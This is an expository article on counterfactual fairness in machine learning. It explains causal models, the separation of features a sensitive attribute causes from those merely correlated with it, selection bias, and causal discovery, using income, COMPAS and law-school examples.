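# Separating features a sensitive attribute causes from features only correlated with it in fair prediction

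## Causal models and counterfactual fairness

Fair machine learning studies how predictive models treat different groups of people and how to correct unjust treatment. The models usually estimate outcomes such as income, grades, loan defaults or reoffending. Whoever builds such a model first chooses a sensitive attribute $A$, such as sex or race, whose influence on the prediction they want to limit. One approach, which took shape around 2017, uses cause and effect to separate features that would change if $A$ changed from those that would stay the same, even if they differ between groups.

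Suppose a model predicts income from census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute $A$. Sex may influence a person's occupation through schooling, hiring and stereotypes about which jobs suit men and women. It cannot influence age, because a person would be the same age had they been born the other sex. Occupation is therefore a caused feature ($D$) and age a non-caused feature ($R$). *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) divides features from the 2018 American Community Survey this way in an experiment on predicting whether a person earns more than 42,000 dollars a year. It treats age, race and nationality as non-caused, and family status, education and work information as caused.

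### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting sex from a model's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not fully remove its influence, because the remaining features carry much of the same information. *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) predicts income using 2000 census data on programmers and engineers in Silicon Valley. In that data, a man was three times as likely as a woman to work in one particular occupation out of six. A model that receives occupation but not sex will still give men and women different predictions, and part of the difference will be due to sex.

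Deleting the sensitive attribute $A$ can even create unfairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a car insurer that predicts accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer deletes race and prices by car colour, it overcharges members of that race. If it keeps race in a linear regression, the regression subtracts the part of the colour preference that race explains, leaving the part that reflects aggressive driving. The right treatment of $A$ therefore depends on how the variables cause one another, which the data table alone does not show.

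### Structural causal models

A structural causal model writes this information down. In the formulation that Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it has four parts: the observed variables, the hidden factors behind them, one equation for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the hidden factors. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes, known as its parents, and from a hidden factor. For the income case, with invented numbers, two equations do the work:

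$$D = 2A + U_D$$
$$Y = 5D + 0.5R + U_Y$$

Here $A$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, $D$ scores how well an occupation pays, $R$ is age in years and $Y$ is income in thousands of dollars. The hidden factor $U_D$ covers everything apart from sex that influences a person's occupation (talent, family money, luck), and $U_Y$ covers the remaining influences on income. Sex and age have no parents in this model, so each equals its own hidden factor, which for age is $U_R$.

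The causal graph is the same model without its equations. It has a node for each observed variable and an arrow from each parent to its child, which gives $A \to D \to Y$ and $R \to Y$. The descendants of $A$ are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards, here $D$ and $Y$. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that drawing an arrow is a weak assumption, since it only allows for an influence, whereas omitting one rules out any direct influence. The strong assumptions in this graph are therefore that no arrow runs from sex to age and, less plausibly, that none runs directly from sex to income.

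An intervention on $A$ replaces the equation for $A$ with a constant, such as $A = 1$, and leaves every other equation unchanged. This differs from selecting the people who already have $A = 1$, since the men in a data set may also be older than the women for reasons unrelated to any effect of sex.

Some statisticians object that nobody can set a person's sex or race, so talk of their effects has no clear meaning. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, calls that stance untenable. His model of a house fire uses the same calculation to find the causal contribution of the oxygen in the room, which nobody can practically remove, and that of the struck match. Kusner and colleagues add that an intervention on race is shorthand for a bundle of narrower ones, some of which experimenters do carry out, for example by changing the names on job applications. These arguments are a fair defence of writing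 the equations, but the analyst still has to say which of the narrower changes an arrow from sex to occupation stands for.

### The three steps of a counterfactual

Suppose a 40-year-old woman has an occupation score of 3 and earns $38,000. Using the model to calculate what she would earn had she been a man takes three steps.

1. Infer the hidden factors from what is known about her. The first equation reads $3 = 2 \cdot 0 + U_D$, so $U_D = 3$. The second reads $38 = 15 + 20 + U_Y$, so $U_Y = 3$.
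2. Change $A$, by replacing its equation with $A = 1$.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the same hidden factors. Her occupation score becomes $2 + 3 = 5$ and her income $25 + 20 + 3 = 48$, while her age stays at 40.

The standard names for the steps are abduction, action and prediction. Abduction distinguishes a counterfactual from a forecast about an intervention, as an example from Pearl shows. A player wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. Telling the player which side to guess does not change the expected winnings. But a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost, because winning shows how the coin fell. An experiment on the average effect of guessing heads cannot provide that information.

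In the income model, the equations determine each hidden factor exactly, because each equation adds a single unknown number. In other models, several values of the hidden factors fit the same person. The first step then gives a probability distribution over those values, and the third step turns it into a distribution over outcomes.

### The definition

Write $X$ for all the observed features other than $A$, so that $X$ covers both $D$ and $R$, and write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction. Let $e$ stand for the evidence about one actual person, namely that their attribute is $a$ and their other features are $x$, and let $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ be the prediction that the three steps give for that person when the second step sets $A$ to $a'$. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every such person,

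$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid e) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid e)$$

for every prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute can take. The evidence $e$ is the same on both sides, and the first step infers the hidden factors from it. The subscripts are the second step. On the left $A$ keeps the person's own value, and on the right it takes the other one. The equation holds if the recomputed prediction has the same distribution either way.

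The predictor $\hat{Y} = 5D + 0.5R$, the most accurate one available in the income model, fails this test even though it does not use sex as an input. It predicts 35 for the woman above and would have predicted 45 had she been a man.

The condition constrains the prediction $\hat{Y}$, not the outcome $Y$. Her actual income would also have changed from 38 to 48, so a perfect forecaster would violate counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues intend this. If past outcomes reflect unfair treatment, a model that reproduces them faithfully will repeat it. The definition also doesn't require accuracy. Silva, one of the four people who proposed it, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that a coin flip satisfies it.

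Counterfactual fairness has to hold for each individual. A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction stay the same when one intervenes on the sensitive attribute $A$ for everyone. Kusner and colleagues reject that rule because a model could satisfy it while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

*Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler form of the condition for predictors that take only $R$ and $D$ as inputs. Changing a person's sex does not change their age, so only the caused features matter. The prediction must stay the same when the person's caused features are replaced with the values they would have had under the other value of $A$. The difficulty is that nobody observes those values.

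### The non-descendant lemma

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of the sensitive attribute $A$.

The proof follows the three steps for one person. The first step infers the hidden factors from the person's real data, and both sides of the definition use the same ones. The second step changes only the equation for $A$. A variable that does not descend from $A$ is computed from its own hidden factor and its parents. None of its ancestors can be $A$ or a descendant of $A$, because the variable would then descend from $A$ too. Its value therefore stays the same, and any function that uses only such variables returns the same output. When the first step gives a distribution over hidden factors, the argument holds for each possible value, so the two distributions also match.

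An income predictor that uses only age is therefore counterfactually fair with respect to sex. A predictor that uses a cause of the attribute is also counterfactually fair. If race is $A$, the mother's race is a parent of $A$, so the lemma allows a predictor to use it. Kusner and colleagues answer that the problem in such cases is the choice of protected attributes, and that an analyst who protects race should normally protect the mother's race too. Some readers took this as a formal requirement, but Silva has since said that it never was one, and that choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgement made before the definition is applied.

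The lemma gives a sufficient condition. A predictor can use descendants of $A$ and still be fair if the influence of $A$ cancels out, and the insurance example shows how. Let the preference for red cars be $D = \alpha A + \beta U_D$ and let accidents be $Y = \gamma U_D$. A least-squares regression of $Y$ on both $D$ and $A$ gives $D$ the weight $\gamma/\beta$ and $A$ the weight $-\alpha\gamma/\beta$. Substitute the equation for $D$:

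$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}(\alpha A + \beta U_D) - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta} A = \gamma U_D$$

The attribute's effect drops out here, but this does not always happen. In the income model, pay depends on the occupation itself, so a regression on sex, occupation and age gives sex a weight of zero and returns the unfair predictor $5D + 0.5R$.

### Using the hidden factors behind caused features

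Under the lemma, a predictor may use hidden factors as well as observed non-descendants of $A$, because hidden factors have no parents and so are also non-descendants. Without them, a predictor would often have almost nothing to use. When Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on law school applicants, they judged every observed score to be a descendant of race and sex.

In the income model the modeller can compute $U_D = D - 2A$ for anyone whose sex and occupation are on record. If half the population are men, and sex is unrelated to age and to the hidden factors, the most accurate predictor that uses only $R$ and $U_D$ is

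$$\hat{Y} = 5(U_D + 1) + 0.5R$$

where the 1 is the average of $2A$. The woman in the example gets a prediction of 40, and she would have got 40 as a man. Computing it requires her sex as an input, which is the reverse of deleting it.

A man of 40 with the same occupation score of 3 has a hidden factor of only 1, so his prediction is 30. He and the woman are the same age and work in equally paid occupations, and the unconstrained model would predict an income of 35 for each, but their predictions now differ by ten thousand dollars. The justification is that she reached her occupation despite a two-point handicap. Silva makes the same argument for a disabled university applicant with the same grades as another applicant. If the disability can only lower grades, a predictor that increases with the grades a person would get with or without the disability will rank the disabled applicant at least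 as high.

Silva also raises an objection he considers stronger. A business owner who faces local prejudice is more likely to default on a loan, and removing the effect of the prejudice from the prediction doesn't remove the prejudice itself, so the loan may not help the applicant. He answers that banks, universities and governments should bear more of the burden of failure. That may well be right, but it is an argument about policy, and making it means accepting that a counterfactually fair prediction can differ from the best forecast.

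How much a modeller can extract from the caused features depends on how much the modeller is willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- At Level 1 the predictor uses only observed non-descendants. The analyst needs to know which features descend from $A$ and nothing more.
- At Level 2 the analyst postulates hidden causes, such as a student's knowledge, and infers a distribution over them from the observed features.
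- At Level 3 the analyst writes exact equations with an added error term, as in the income model, and uses the calculated errors as inputs.

Training works the same way at the two higher levels. For each person in the data, the procedure draws several values of the hidden factors from their distribution given that person's features and attribute, then fits a predictor to those values and the observed non-descendants. For a new person, it averages the predictions over the possible values of the hidden factors. The method relies on correct equations, and Kusner and colleagues warn that even experiments on every variable could not in general confirm them.

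### Demographic parity

Demographic parity is an older and simpler requirement, namely that predictions have the same distribution in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 1)$$

Anyone with the predictions and the group labels can check statistical parity without a causal model. Its causal counterpart is the total effect, the change in the probability of an outcome when one sets $A$ to one value instead of another. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, show that the two can differ, using an invented table of 24 job applicants. Five of the 12 women and five of the 12 men get a job, so the parity gap is zero. The table also stipulates what would have happened to each applicant had they been of the other sex. If all 24 were women, 12 would get a job, and if all were men, nine would. The total effect of being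 a woman is therefore an advantage of 12.5 percentage points, even though the hiring rates are equal. This effect is an average over all applicants, and one of the rejected women would have got the job as a man.

Counterfactual fairness does not imply demographic parity. Suppose the men in the income data are on average four years older than the women, because of how people were selected into the data or because of a shared cause. The predictor $5(U_D + 1) + 0.5R$ stays counterfactually fair, since changing a person's sex would not change their age. But its average prediction will be 2,000 dollars higher for men than for women. Parity does follow if the predictor uses only hidden factors that are independent of $A$.

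Demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness either. A 2023 paper by Rosenblatt and Witter claimed that the two requirements are equivalent, and Silva wrote his note to refute it. In a simple version of his counterexample, a caused feature $D$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and the prediction equals $D$, so demographic parity holds. Now take a person with $D = x$. Had $A$ been different, this person's $D$ would have a normal distribution with mean $\rho x$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the values of $D$ that one person would have under the two values of $A$. The prediction stays at $x$ only if $\rho = 1$. We cannot estimate $\rho$ from any data set, because we observe only one of the two values for each person. An analyst who writes $D = 2A + U_D$, with the same hidden $U_D$ for a person under either sex,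 has assumed that $\rho = 1$.

### The Standard Fairness Model

Drawing a full causal graph means taking a position on every pair of variables. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template that asks for much less, the Standard Fairness Model, in which every variable goes into one of four groups. These are its groups, with the census case and a second one about COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants that the courts of Broward County, Florida, use:

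| Group | Census income | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute ($A$) | Sex | Race |
| Non-caused features ($R$) | Age, race, nationality | Sex, age |
| Caused features ($D$) | Family status, education, work | Juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of charge |
| Outcome ($Y$) | Income above 42,000 dollars | Reoffending within two years |

Sex and race change places between the two columns, so whether a feature counts as caused depends on the attribute under study.

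The arrows run from $A$ to $D$ and $Y$, from $R$ to $D$ and $Y$, and from $D$ to $Y$. A dashed two-headed arrow between $A$ and $R$ allows them to be correlated without either causing the other. The attribute $A$ can therefore be linked to the outcome $Y$ directly, through the caused features $D$, or through its correlation with the non-caused features $R$. The template does not specify the arrows within each group, so an analyst need not decide whether education affects family status or the reverse. But it assumes that no hidden factor affects more than one group, except that one may affect both $A$ and $R$.

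The template is popular because it is simple. Ma and colleagues build on it because it only requires knowing which features descend from the attribute, and *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) adopts the same graph. Researchers must still decide which features those are, and careful researchers disagree. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a feature that the attribute does not influence, but Kusner and colleagues, in an example about predicting crime, draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood because housing segregation has influenced where people live.

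## How a feature can be correlated with the attribute but not caused by it

The disagreement over zip code is about why race and address are correlated. If housing segregation is the reason, race causes address. But a feature can have the same correlation with race when race has no influence on it. Apart from chance, this happens because something else influences both, or because of how people came to be in the data set.

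### Shared causes

A person's race depends on their parents' ancestry, and their birthplace partly does too, because families of the same ancestry have often settled in the same places. Race and birthplace are therefore correlated, even if changing a person's race would not change their birthplace. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) treats birthplace this way in an analysis of race and reoffending scores. Birthplace is then a confounder, a variable linked to both the attribute and the outcome without being an effect of the attribute.

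Even sex, which seems to be set at random at conception, can be correlated with features it does not cause. Plečko and Bareinboim point to China's one-child policy, which mainly affected urban areas and visibly shifted the sex ratio there towards boys. Where parents lived therefore influenced both their child's sex and where the child grew up. In Chinese records, growing up in a city would be correlated with being male, although being male does not cause anyone to grow up in one. The dashed two-headed arrow between $A$ and $R$ in the Standard Fairness Model represents such correlations without requiring the analyst to specify how they arose.

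The part of a group gap that arises in this way is the spurious effect. Write $Y_a$ for the outcome a person would have if $A$ were set to $a$. The spurious effect compares the two groups after setting everyone's attribute to the same value:

$$SE = P(Y_{a_0} = y \mid A = a_1) - P(Y_{a_0} = y \mid A = a_0)$$

In the income model where men are four years older on average, setting everyone's sex to female would still leave an average income gap of 2,000 dollars, all of it due to age.

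### Selection into the data

Many data sets on income contain only people who work. Suppose a town has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group is 45 or older, so sex and age are unrelated. The employment rates below are invented.

| Group | In the town | Share who work | Recorded workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 45 | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Women 45 and over | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Men under 45 | 500 | 80% | 400 |
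| Men 45 and over | 500 | 60% | 300 |

Among the recorded workers, 33% of the women are 45 or older (150 of 450), against 43% of the men (300 of 700). Sex and age are correlated in this data set, although neither influences the other and no third factor influences both. The correlation arises because both influence whether a person works, and the data set includes only people who do.

Selection does not always have this result. Let $S = 1$ mean that a person is in the data. If sex and age are independent in the town, Bayes' rule gives the age distribution among recorded people of sex $a$:

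$$P(R = r \mid A = a, S = 1) = P(R = r)\,\frac{P(S = 1 \mid A = a, R = r)}{P(S = 1 \mid A = a)}$$

This is the same for both sexes only if the fraction does not depend on $a$. That holds exactly when the chance of being recorded is a product, one factor depending on sex and the other on age:

$$P(S = 1 \mid A = a, R = r) = g(a)\,h(r)$$

In the table, being older multiplies a man's chance of being recorded by 0.75 and a woman's by 0.5, so the condition fails. If 45% of the older women had worked, older women would have made up 225 of the 525 recorded women, or 43%, the same share as among recorded men. Nothing in a real labour market keeps the two multipliers equal.

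UCI Adult, the data set that fairness researchers use most, is selected in this way. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced its 48,842 rows to the 1994 Current Population Survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that use it. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), its weekly working hours run from 1 to 99, so everyone in it works. Ding and colleagues built a replacement from the American Community Survey, keeping only people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least 100 dollars. For 2018 that leaves 1,664,500 people. A companion data set on employment, drawn from the same survey, has 3,236,107 because it keeps people aged 16 to 90 whether or not they work. People are legally required to answer the American Community Survey, so the original sample represents the population well, but the filter removes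 about half of it.

People also select themselves when they decide whether to apply. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm with a history of discriminatory hiring that women know not to apply to. The proportion of women among its hires may exactly match the proportion among its applicants, because the discrimination has already discouraged women from applying.

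### The independence argument

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic argued in 2022 that the causal models common in fairness research rest on an assumption that normally holds only in a randomised trial. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Suppose that the hidden factors are independent of one another and that nothing in the model causes $A$. Then $A$ depends only on its own hidden factor.
2. Let $D_a$ and $R_a$ be the features a person would have if $A$ were set to $a$. Setting $A$ removes its equation, so these features depend only on the constant $a$ and on the hidden factors $U_D$ and $U_R$.
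3. Since $U_D$ and $U_R$ are independent of the factor behind $A$, the counterfactual features are independent of the person's actual attribute.
4. A non-caused feature has the same value whatever $A$ is, so $R_a$ is simply $R$. Every non-caused feature must therefore be independent of $A$.

The third step is the property that a randomised trial achieves by tossing a coin, which statisticians call ignorability. How a patient would fare on the drug does not depend on the coin toss, so the treated and untreated patients are comparable. The fourth step turns this into something we can check. If age is a non-caused feature but is correlated with sex in the data set, at least one assumption is wrong. Either $A$ has a cause in the model, the hidden factors are linked, selection has altered the sample, or the analyst has misclassified a caused feature as non-caused. We cannot tell which from the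 correlation alone.

There is no such direct check for the caused features, because independence of $D_0$ and $A$ concerns the occupation that men would have had as women, which nobody observes.

In discussing conflicts between fairness criteria, Kusner and colleagues did assume that the attribute and the outcome share no causes, "as expected for demographic attributes". The assumption is natural because race and sex are settled before nearly everything else in a person's life, but parents' circumstances come earlier still. Silva, who calls the 2022 paper excellent and fully agrees that selection matters, replies that papers introducing a new idea keep their examples simple. He is right that the definition of counterfactual fairness does not require independence, and the three steps for computing a counterfactual still work in a model with linked hidden factors. But the argument does undermine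 the model most analysts write, which assumes independence for convenience.

### An example from law school admissions

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic also describe applicants to law school, with a severe disability as the sensitive attribute. On average, people with the disability can study for only half as long each day. Someone with the disability who still earns the grades and test scores to apply is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without it. A standard causal model does not account for this and gives that person the counterfactual scores of an average applicant.

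This example uses invented numbers to show how the error arises. Suppose talent $U_D$ takes the values 1 to 6 with equal frequency both in people with the disability and in people without it. The test score is $D = U_D - 2A$, where $A = 1$ for people with the disability and $A = 0$ for everyone else. People apply only if they score at least 3.

- Applicants without the disability have talent 3, 4, 5 or 6, and their average score is 4.5.
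- Applicants with the disability have talent 5 or 6, so they score 3 or 4, and their average is 3.5.

An analyst who sees only applicants and assumes that talent is independent of the disability will take the one-point difference in average scores as the effect of the disability, but the true effect is two points. A disabled applicant who scored 4 would have scored 6 without the disability, but the fitted model predicts 5. For the average disabled applicant, who scored 3.5, it predicts 4.5, the same as the average score of the other applicants.

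Silva's point about ranking applicants with equal grades holds in this example, because a disabled applicant with a score of 4 counts as a 5. But the correction is half as large as it should be until the analyst models who applies.

In the table of workers, being recorded depended only on sex and age, so selection correlated the attribute with $R$ but not with the hidden factor $U_D$. When entry into the data depends on a caused feature such as a test score, selection correlates $U_D$ with the attribute, and the counterfactuals are then wrong even if every non-caused feature passes the independence check.

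Another check sometimes catches the problem. Kusner and colleagues note that if the analyst calculates the hidden factor exactly from an equation such as $D = \alpha A + U_D$, a predictor based on it should satisfy demographic parity, which the analyst can test against the data. In the law school example, the calculated talents are 3, 4, 5 and 6 for applicants without the disability and 4 and 5 for those with it. A least-squares fit forces the two averages to be equal, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake, but comparing the whole distributions would because their spreads differ.

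### Tests on real data

Plečko and Bareinboim ran the independence check on two standard data sets. In Adult, they tested whether the sensitive attribute, sex, is independent of age and of race. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, they tested whether the sensitive attribute, race, is independent of age and of sex. They rejected independence in all four tests, with p-values below 0.001, which means that chance alone would produce correlations this strong in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Neither data set records the factors that might explain these correlations.

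These results rule out the simple model for both data sets, but a p-value is a poor guide to how much that matters, because in a table of 48,842 rows a correlation of about 0.015 reaches the same threshold. The size of the dependence and how strongly the feature predicts the outcome are better guides to whether the model's failure will distort a prediction.

Among benchmark data sets connected to a real decision, Fawkes and colleagues found selection bias in 85%, although their itemised list marks 11 of 12 (92%). A bank's marketing data covers only customers who answered the phone. Credit data records defaults only for people who already have credit. Universities would fit a model to admitted students but apply it to all applicants. A data set on crime in American communities excludes many in the Midwest because of disputes over the reporting of rape statistics. The count excludes the Adult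 data set because Fawkes and colleagues class its prediction task as synthetic.

Their definition of selection bias covers any mismatch between the people recorded and the people the model is for, so the 85% is not the share of data sets in which selection correlates the attribute with features it doesn't cause. Whether selection does this depends on the product condition. Still, they observe that the protected attribute almost always affects who is in such a data set, which makes it hard to assume that selection is harmless.

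### Ancestral closure

A cause of the protected attribute may itself need protection. When only the child's race is protected, the non-descendant lemma allows a predictor to use the mother's race. Suppose a lender replaces the applicant's race with the mother's race and charges more when the mother is Black. The lender's model satisfies counterfactual fairness, but it would charge most Black applicants more, on a basis that is nearly the same as their own race.

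Ancestral closure adds the causes of $A$, and the causes of those causes, to the protected set. Parents' ancestry, for example, is a cause of both race and birthplace. Once it is protected, birthplace becomes a caused feature because it descends from a protected attribute. If the analyst protects every shared cause, the remaining non-caused features should be independent of the protected set, unless selection makes them dependent.

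The drawback is that a predictor restricted to features the attribute does not cause loses birthplace, and perhaps many other features. Plečko and Bareinboim object that closure requires the analyst to measure every ancestor of the attribute, which is rarely possible, and that it excludes spurious effects by construction. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic were among the readers who mistook closure for a formal requirement. Silva attributes this confusion to a badly titled paragraph that he and his co-authors added after a discussion with reviewers in 2017.

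Silva's version, which treats closure as a prompt to reconsider the protected set, is more workable. Applying closure mechanically to sex in the Chinese example would protect whether a person's parents lived in a city, which few people would regard as sensitive in the same way. Protecting the mother's race is easier to defend, because using it for prediction would bring back much of the disadvantage that protecting race was meant to remove.

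### What remains usable when the assumptions fail

The non-descendant lemma still holds, because its proof does not assume that the hidden factors are independent. A counterfactually fair predictor may therefore use age even when the men in the data are older than the women.

Average causal effects also survive a correlation between $A$ and $R$, provided that the rest of the Standard Fairness Model is right. To find the average effect of sex on income, the analyst compares men and women of the same age and then averages the differences over the ages:

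$$\sum_r \left[P(y \mid A = 1, R = r) - P(y \mid A = 0, R = r)\right] P(R = r)$$

Comparing people of the same age removes the part of the gap due to age. The same calculation works if the correlation comes from selection that depends only on $A$ and $R$. It fails for the law school applicants because their entry depended on the score. Predictors built on the hidden factor $U_D$ need more care, and some later methods learn a hidden factor that may be correlated with the attribute.

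If the analyst knows how selection worked, reweighting can correct for it. In the town, each recorded woman of 45 or over would count as $500/150$, or about 3.3 people, and each younger man as 1.25, which restores equal numbers in all four groups. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) reviews work that sets out precisely when such weights recover the right answer. Running a randomised trial on people who were already selected does not correct for how they were selected. Weights will help a bank only if the applicants it refused would have repaid like the similar ones it accepted.

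Where neither approach is available, the analyst can calculate the lowest and highest values of the effect among all causal models that fit the data and the stated assumptions. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives such bounds for the spurious effect, the direct effect of the attribute and the indirect effect through the caused features, in cases where hidden shared causes may exist.

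For selection, Fawkes and colleagues use the share of people whose prediction would change if their attribute changed, which is zero for a counterfactually fair predictor. They find that if this share is known for the people in the data, the upper and lower limits on the share for the whole population change linearly with the fraction of people missing. If the share is 2% and the data covers 95% of the population, the population share lies between 1.9% (no missing person is affected) and 6.9% (all of them are). If the data covers half the population, as the income filter on the American Community Survey roughly does, the range is 1% to 51%, which is too wide to be much use. The missing people matter only if someone intends to apply the model to people outside the data, which is not the case for a model that will only score people who work.

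## Deciding which observed features the attribute causes

Every method so far requires an analyst to list which features the attribute causes and which it doesn't. Wrongly listing a feature as non-caused is worse than wrongly listing it as caused. If the analyst lists age as an effect of sex, the predictor only loses a feature it could have used fairly. Listing occupation as unaffected by sex lets the effect of sex into the predictor, which the analyst then reports as counterfactually fair.

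### Judgement

For the Adult income data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, Kim and colleagues (2021) list race, age and native country as non-caused features and treat all other features as caused by sex. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use the same lists in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness-aware Domain Generalization in Changing Environments*. The reasoning already given for age also applies to race and native country.

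The doubtful cases are in "everything else", which includes occupation, working hours, marital status, education and capital gains. The relationship column is easy to classify as caused, because its values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex. Education is harder, because sex may have changed how long some people stayed at school but not others. The lists classify whole columns, so a few affected people are enough to make education a caused feature. Capital gains come partly from inherited wealth, which depends mostly on a person's parents, and partly from invested earnings, which sex may influence. Counting the column as caused is the cautious choice, but a predictor limited to non-caused features then also loses the information about inherited wealth.

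Some columns combine a trait the sensitive attribute influences with one it does not. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) uses a data set on urinary infections in young children, with race as the sensitive attribute. One column in the data set separates circumcised boys from girls and uncircumcised boys. Race does not change a child's sex, but circumcision depends on the parents' customs, which differ between ethnic groups.

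Sorting features by judgement takes little effort, and anyone can inspect the resulting lists and object to them. But careful people reach different answers, as they do over zip code, and each answer leads to a different "fair" model.

### Correlation

Correlation alone can't show which features the sensitive attribute causes, but Lin and colleagues used it to help sort the features in 2015 crime records from Chicago's communities. The sensitive attribute was race (Black or non-Black), and they measured each feature's Pearson correlation with it. They classed four features as not caused by race: the number of grocery shops, income per head, the share of adults over 25 without a high school diploma, and crowded housing. They report a correlation with race of 0.0029 for this group and 0.0341 for the caused features.

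Few people who know Chicago's history of segregated housing would agree that race doesn't affect income there. The correlations are also a weak basis for splitting the features, since even the larger one corresponds to about 0.1% of the variance. If each figure averages positive and negative coefficients, strong correlations may have cancelled out, because places with high incomes usually have few adults without a diploma.

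Larger correlations would not solve the problem, because two opposite causal models can produce the same table. In one model, $A$ is a fair coin, and a feature $X$ equals 1 with probability 0.7 when $A = 1$ and 0.3 when $A = 0$. In the other, $X$ is the fair coin and $A$ equals 1 with probability 0.7 when $X = 1$ and 0.3 when $X = 0$. Both give the same proportions:

| | $X = 1$ | $X = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
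| $A = 1$ | 35% | 15% |
| $A = 0$ | 15% | 35% |

The correlation is 0.4 in each case. Setting $A$ to 1 for someone with $A = 0$ raises their chance of having $X = 1$ from 30% to 70% if $A$ causes $X$, but doesn't change $X$ if $X$ causes $A$.

The attribute can also cause a feature without being correlated with it. Let $U_D$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $D = U_D$ when $A = 1$ and $D = -U_D$ when $A = 0$. Half of each group then has $D = 1$, so $A$ and $D$ are independent and no test on them will find a link. Yet changing $A$ would reverse $D$ for every person. Researchers who learn causal graphs from data rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph requires it.

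### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms look at all the variables together, which gives them more to work with than one correlation at a time. Many of them rely on conditional independence: two variables may be related overall but unrelated among people who share the same value of a third. Suppose that the true graph, which the analyst does not know, is

$$\text{sex} \to \text{occupation} \to \text{hours} \leftarrow \text{age}$$

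so that sex affects weekly working hours only through occupation. With enough data, a discovery algorithm would recover part of this graph in three steps.

1. Link every pair of variables, then delete a link wherever the two are independent, either overall or given some of the others. Sex and age are independent, and so are occupation and age. Sex and hours are related, but not among people in the same occupation. Three links remain: sex–occupation, occupation–hours and hours–age.
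2. Look for colliders, variables with arrows coming in from two others that are not linked to each other. Occupation and age are independent overall but related among people who work the same hours. If someone young works 60 hours a week, a demanding occupation is a likely explanation. Only occupation → hours ← age produces this pattern, so both of those arrows now have a direction.
3. Try to direct the link between sex and occupation. Sex and hours are independent given occupation, so occupation is not a collider. But sex → occupation and occupation → sex both satisfy that condition, and the link stays undirected.

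More data cannot determine the direction of the remaining link, between sex and occupation. The probability of each combination of sex and occupation equals $P(\text{sex})\,P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{sex})$ and also $P(\text{occupation})\,P(\text{sex} \mid \text{occupation})$, so either direction fits any data set equally well. The algorithm therefore returns a partly directed graph, which represents every fully directed graph with the same independences.

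Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort features by looking across all the graphs that remain possible:

- A definite descendant of $A$ descends from $A$ in every one of them.
- A definite non-descendant descends from $A$ in none of them.
- A possible descendant descends from $A$ in some but not in others.

In the example, age is a definite non-descendant of sex, while occupation and hours are only possible descendants. If we also know that nothing in the data causes a person's sex, the link between sex and occupation must run from sex to occupation. Occupation and hours are then both definite descendants, because the link occupation → hours is already directed.

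Zuo and colleagues prove that if no feature causes $A$, no feature is left as only a possible descendant of $A$. In that case, every link at $A$ points outwards. Suppose that $A \to V$ and that $V$ has an undirected link to $W$, which has no link to $A$. If the arrow ran from $W$ to $V$, then $V$ would be a collider, and step 2 would have found it. So the arrow must run from $V$ to $W$, and the same argument applies to the next link along.

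By the independence argument of Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, the assumption also implies that $A$ is independent of every feature it does not cause, as long as there are no hidden shared causes and no selection. Under faithfulness, $A$ is related to every feature it does cause. The search then reduces to testing whether each feature is independent of $A$, which is a careful version of sorting by correlation. Zuo and colleagues assume there are no hidden shared causes or selection because discovery algorithms work poorly with them. In the Adult data, however, age and race are both related to sex, so this procedure would list them as effects of sex unless the analyst corrected it.

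A small sample can also hide effects of the attribute. Zuo and colleagues learned a graph from the records of 395 secondary school pupils and concluded that sex causes weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. They class all other features as non-caused, including free time and plans for higher education. With 395 pupils, a correlation must exceed about 0.13 to be significant at the 1% level. Their algorithm compares scores for whole graphs instead of running tests, but it also needs a sizeable correlation before it adds an arrow. The missing arrows are therefore weak evidence that sex has no effect on those features.

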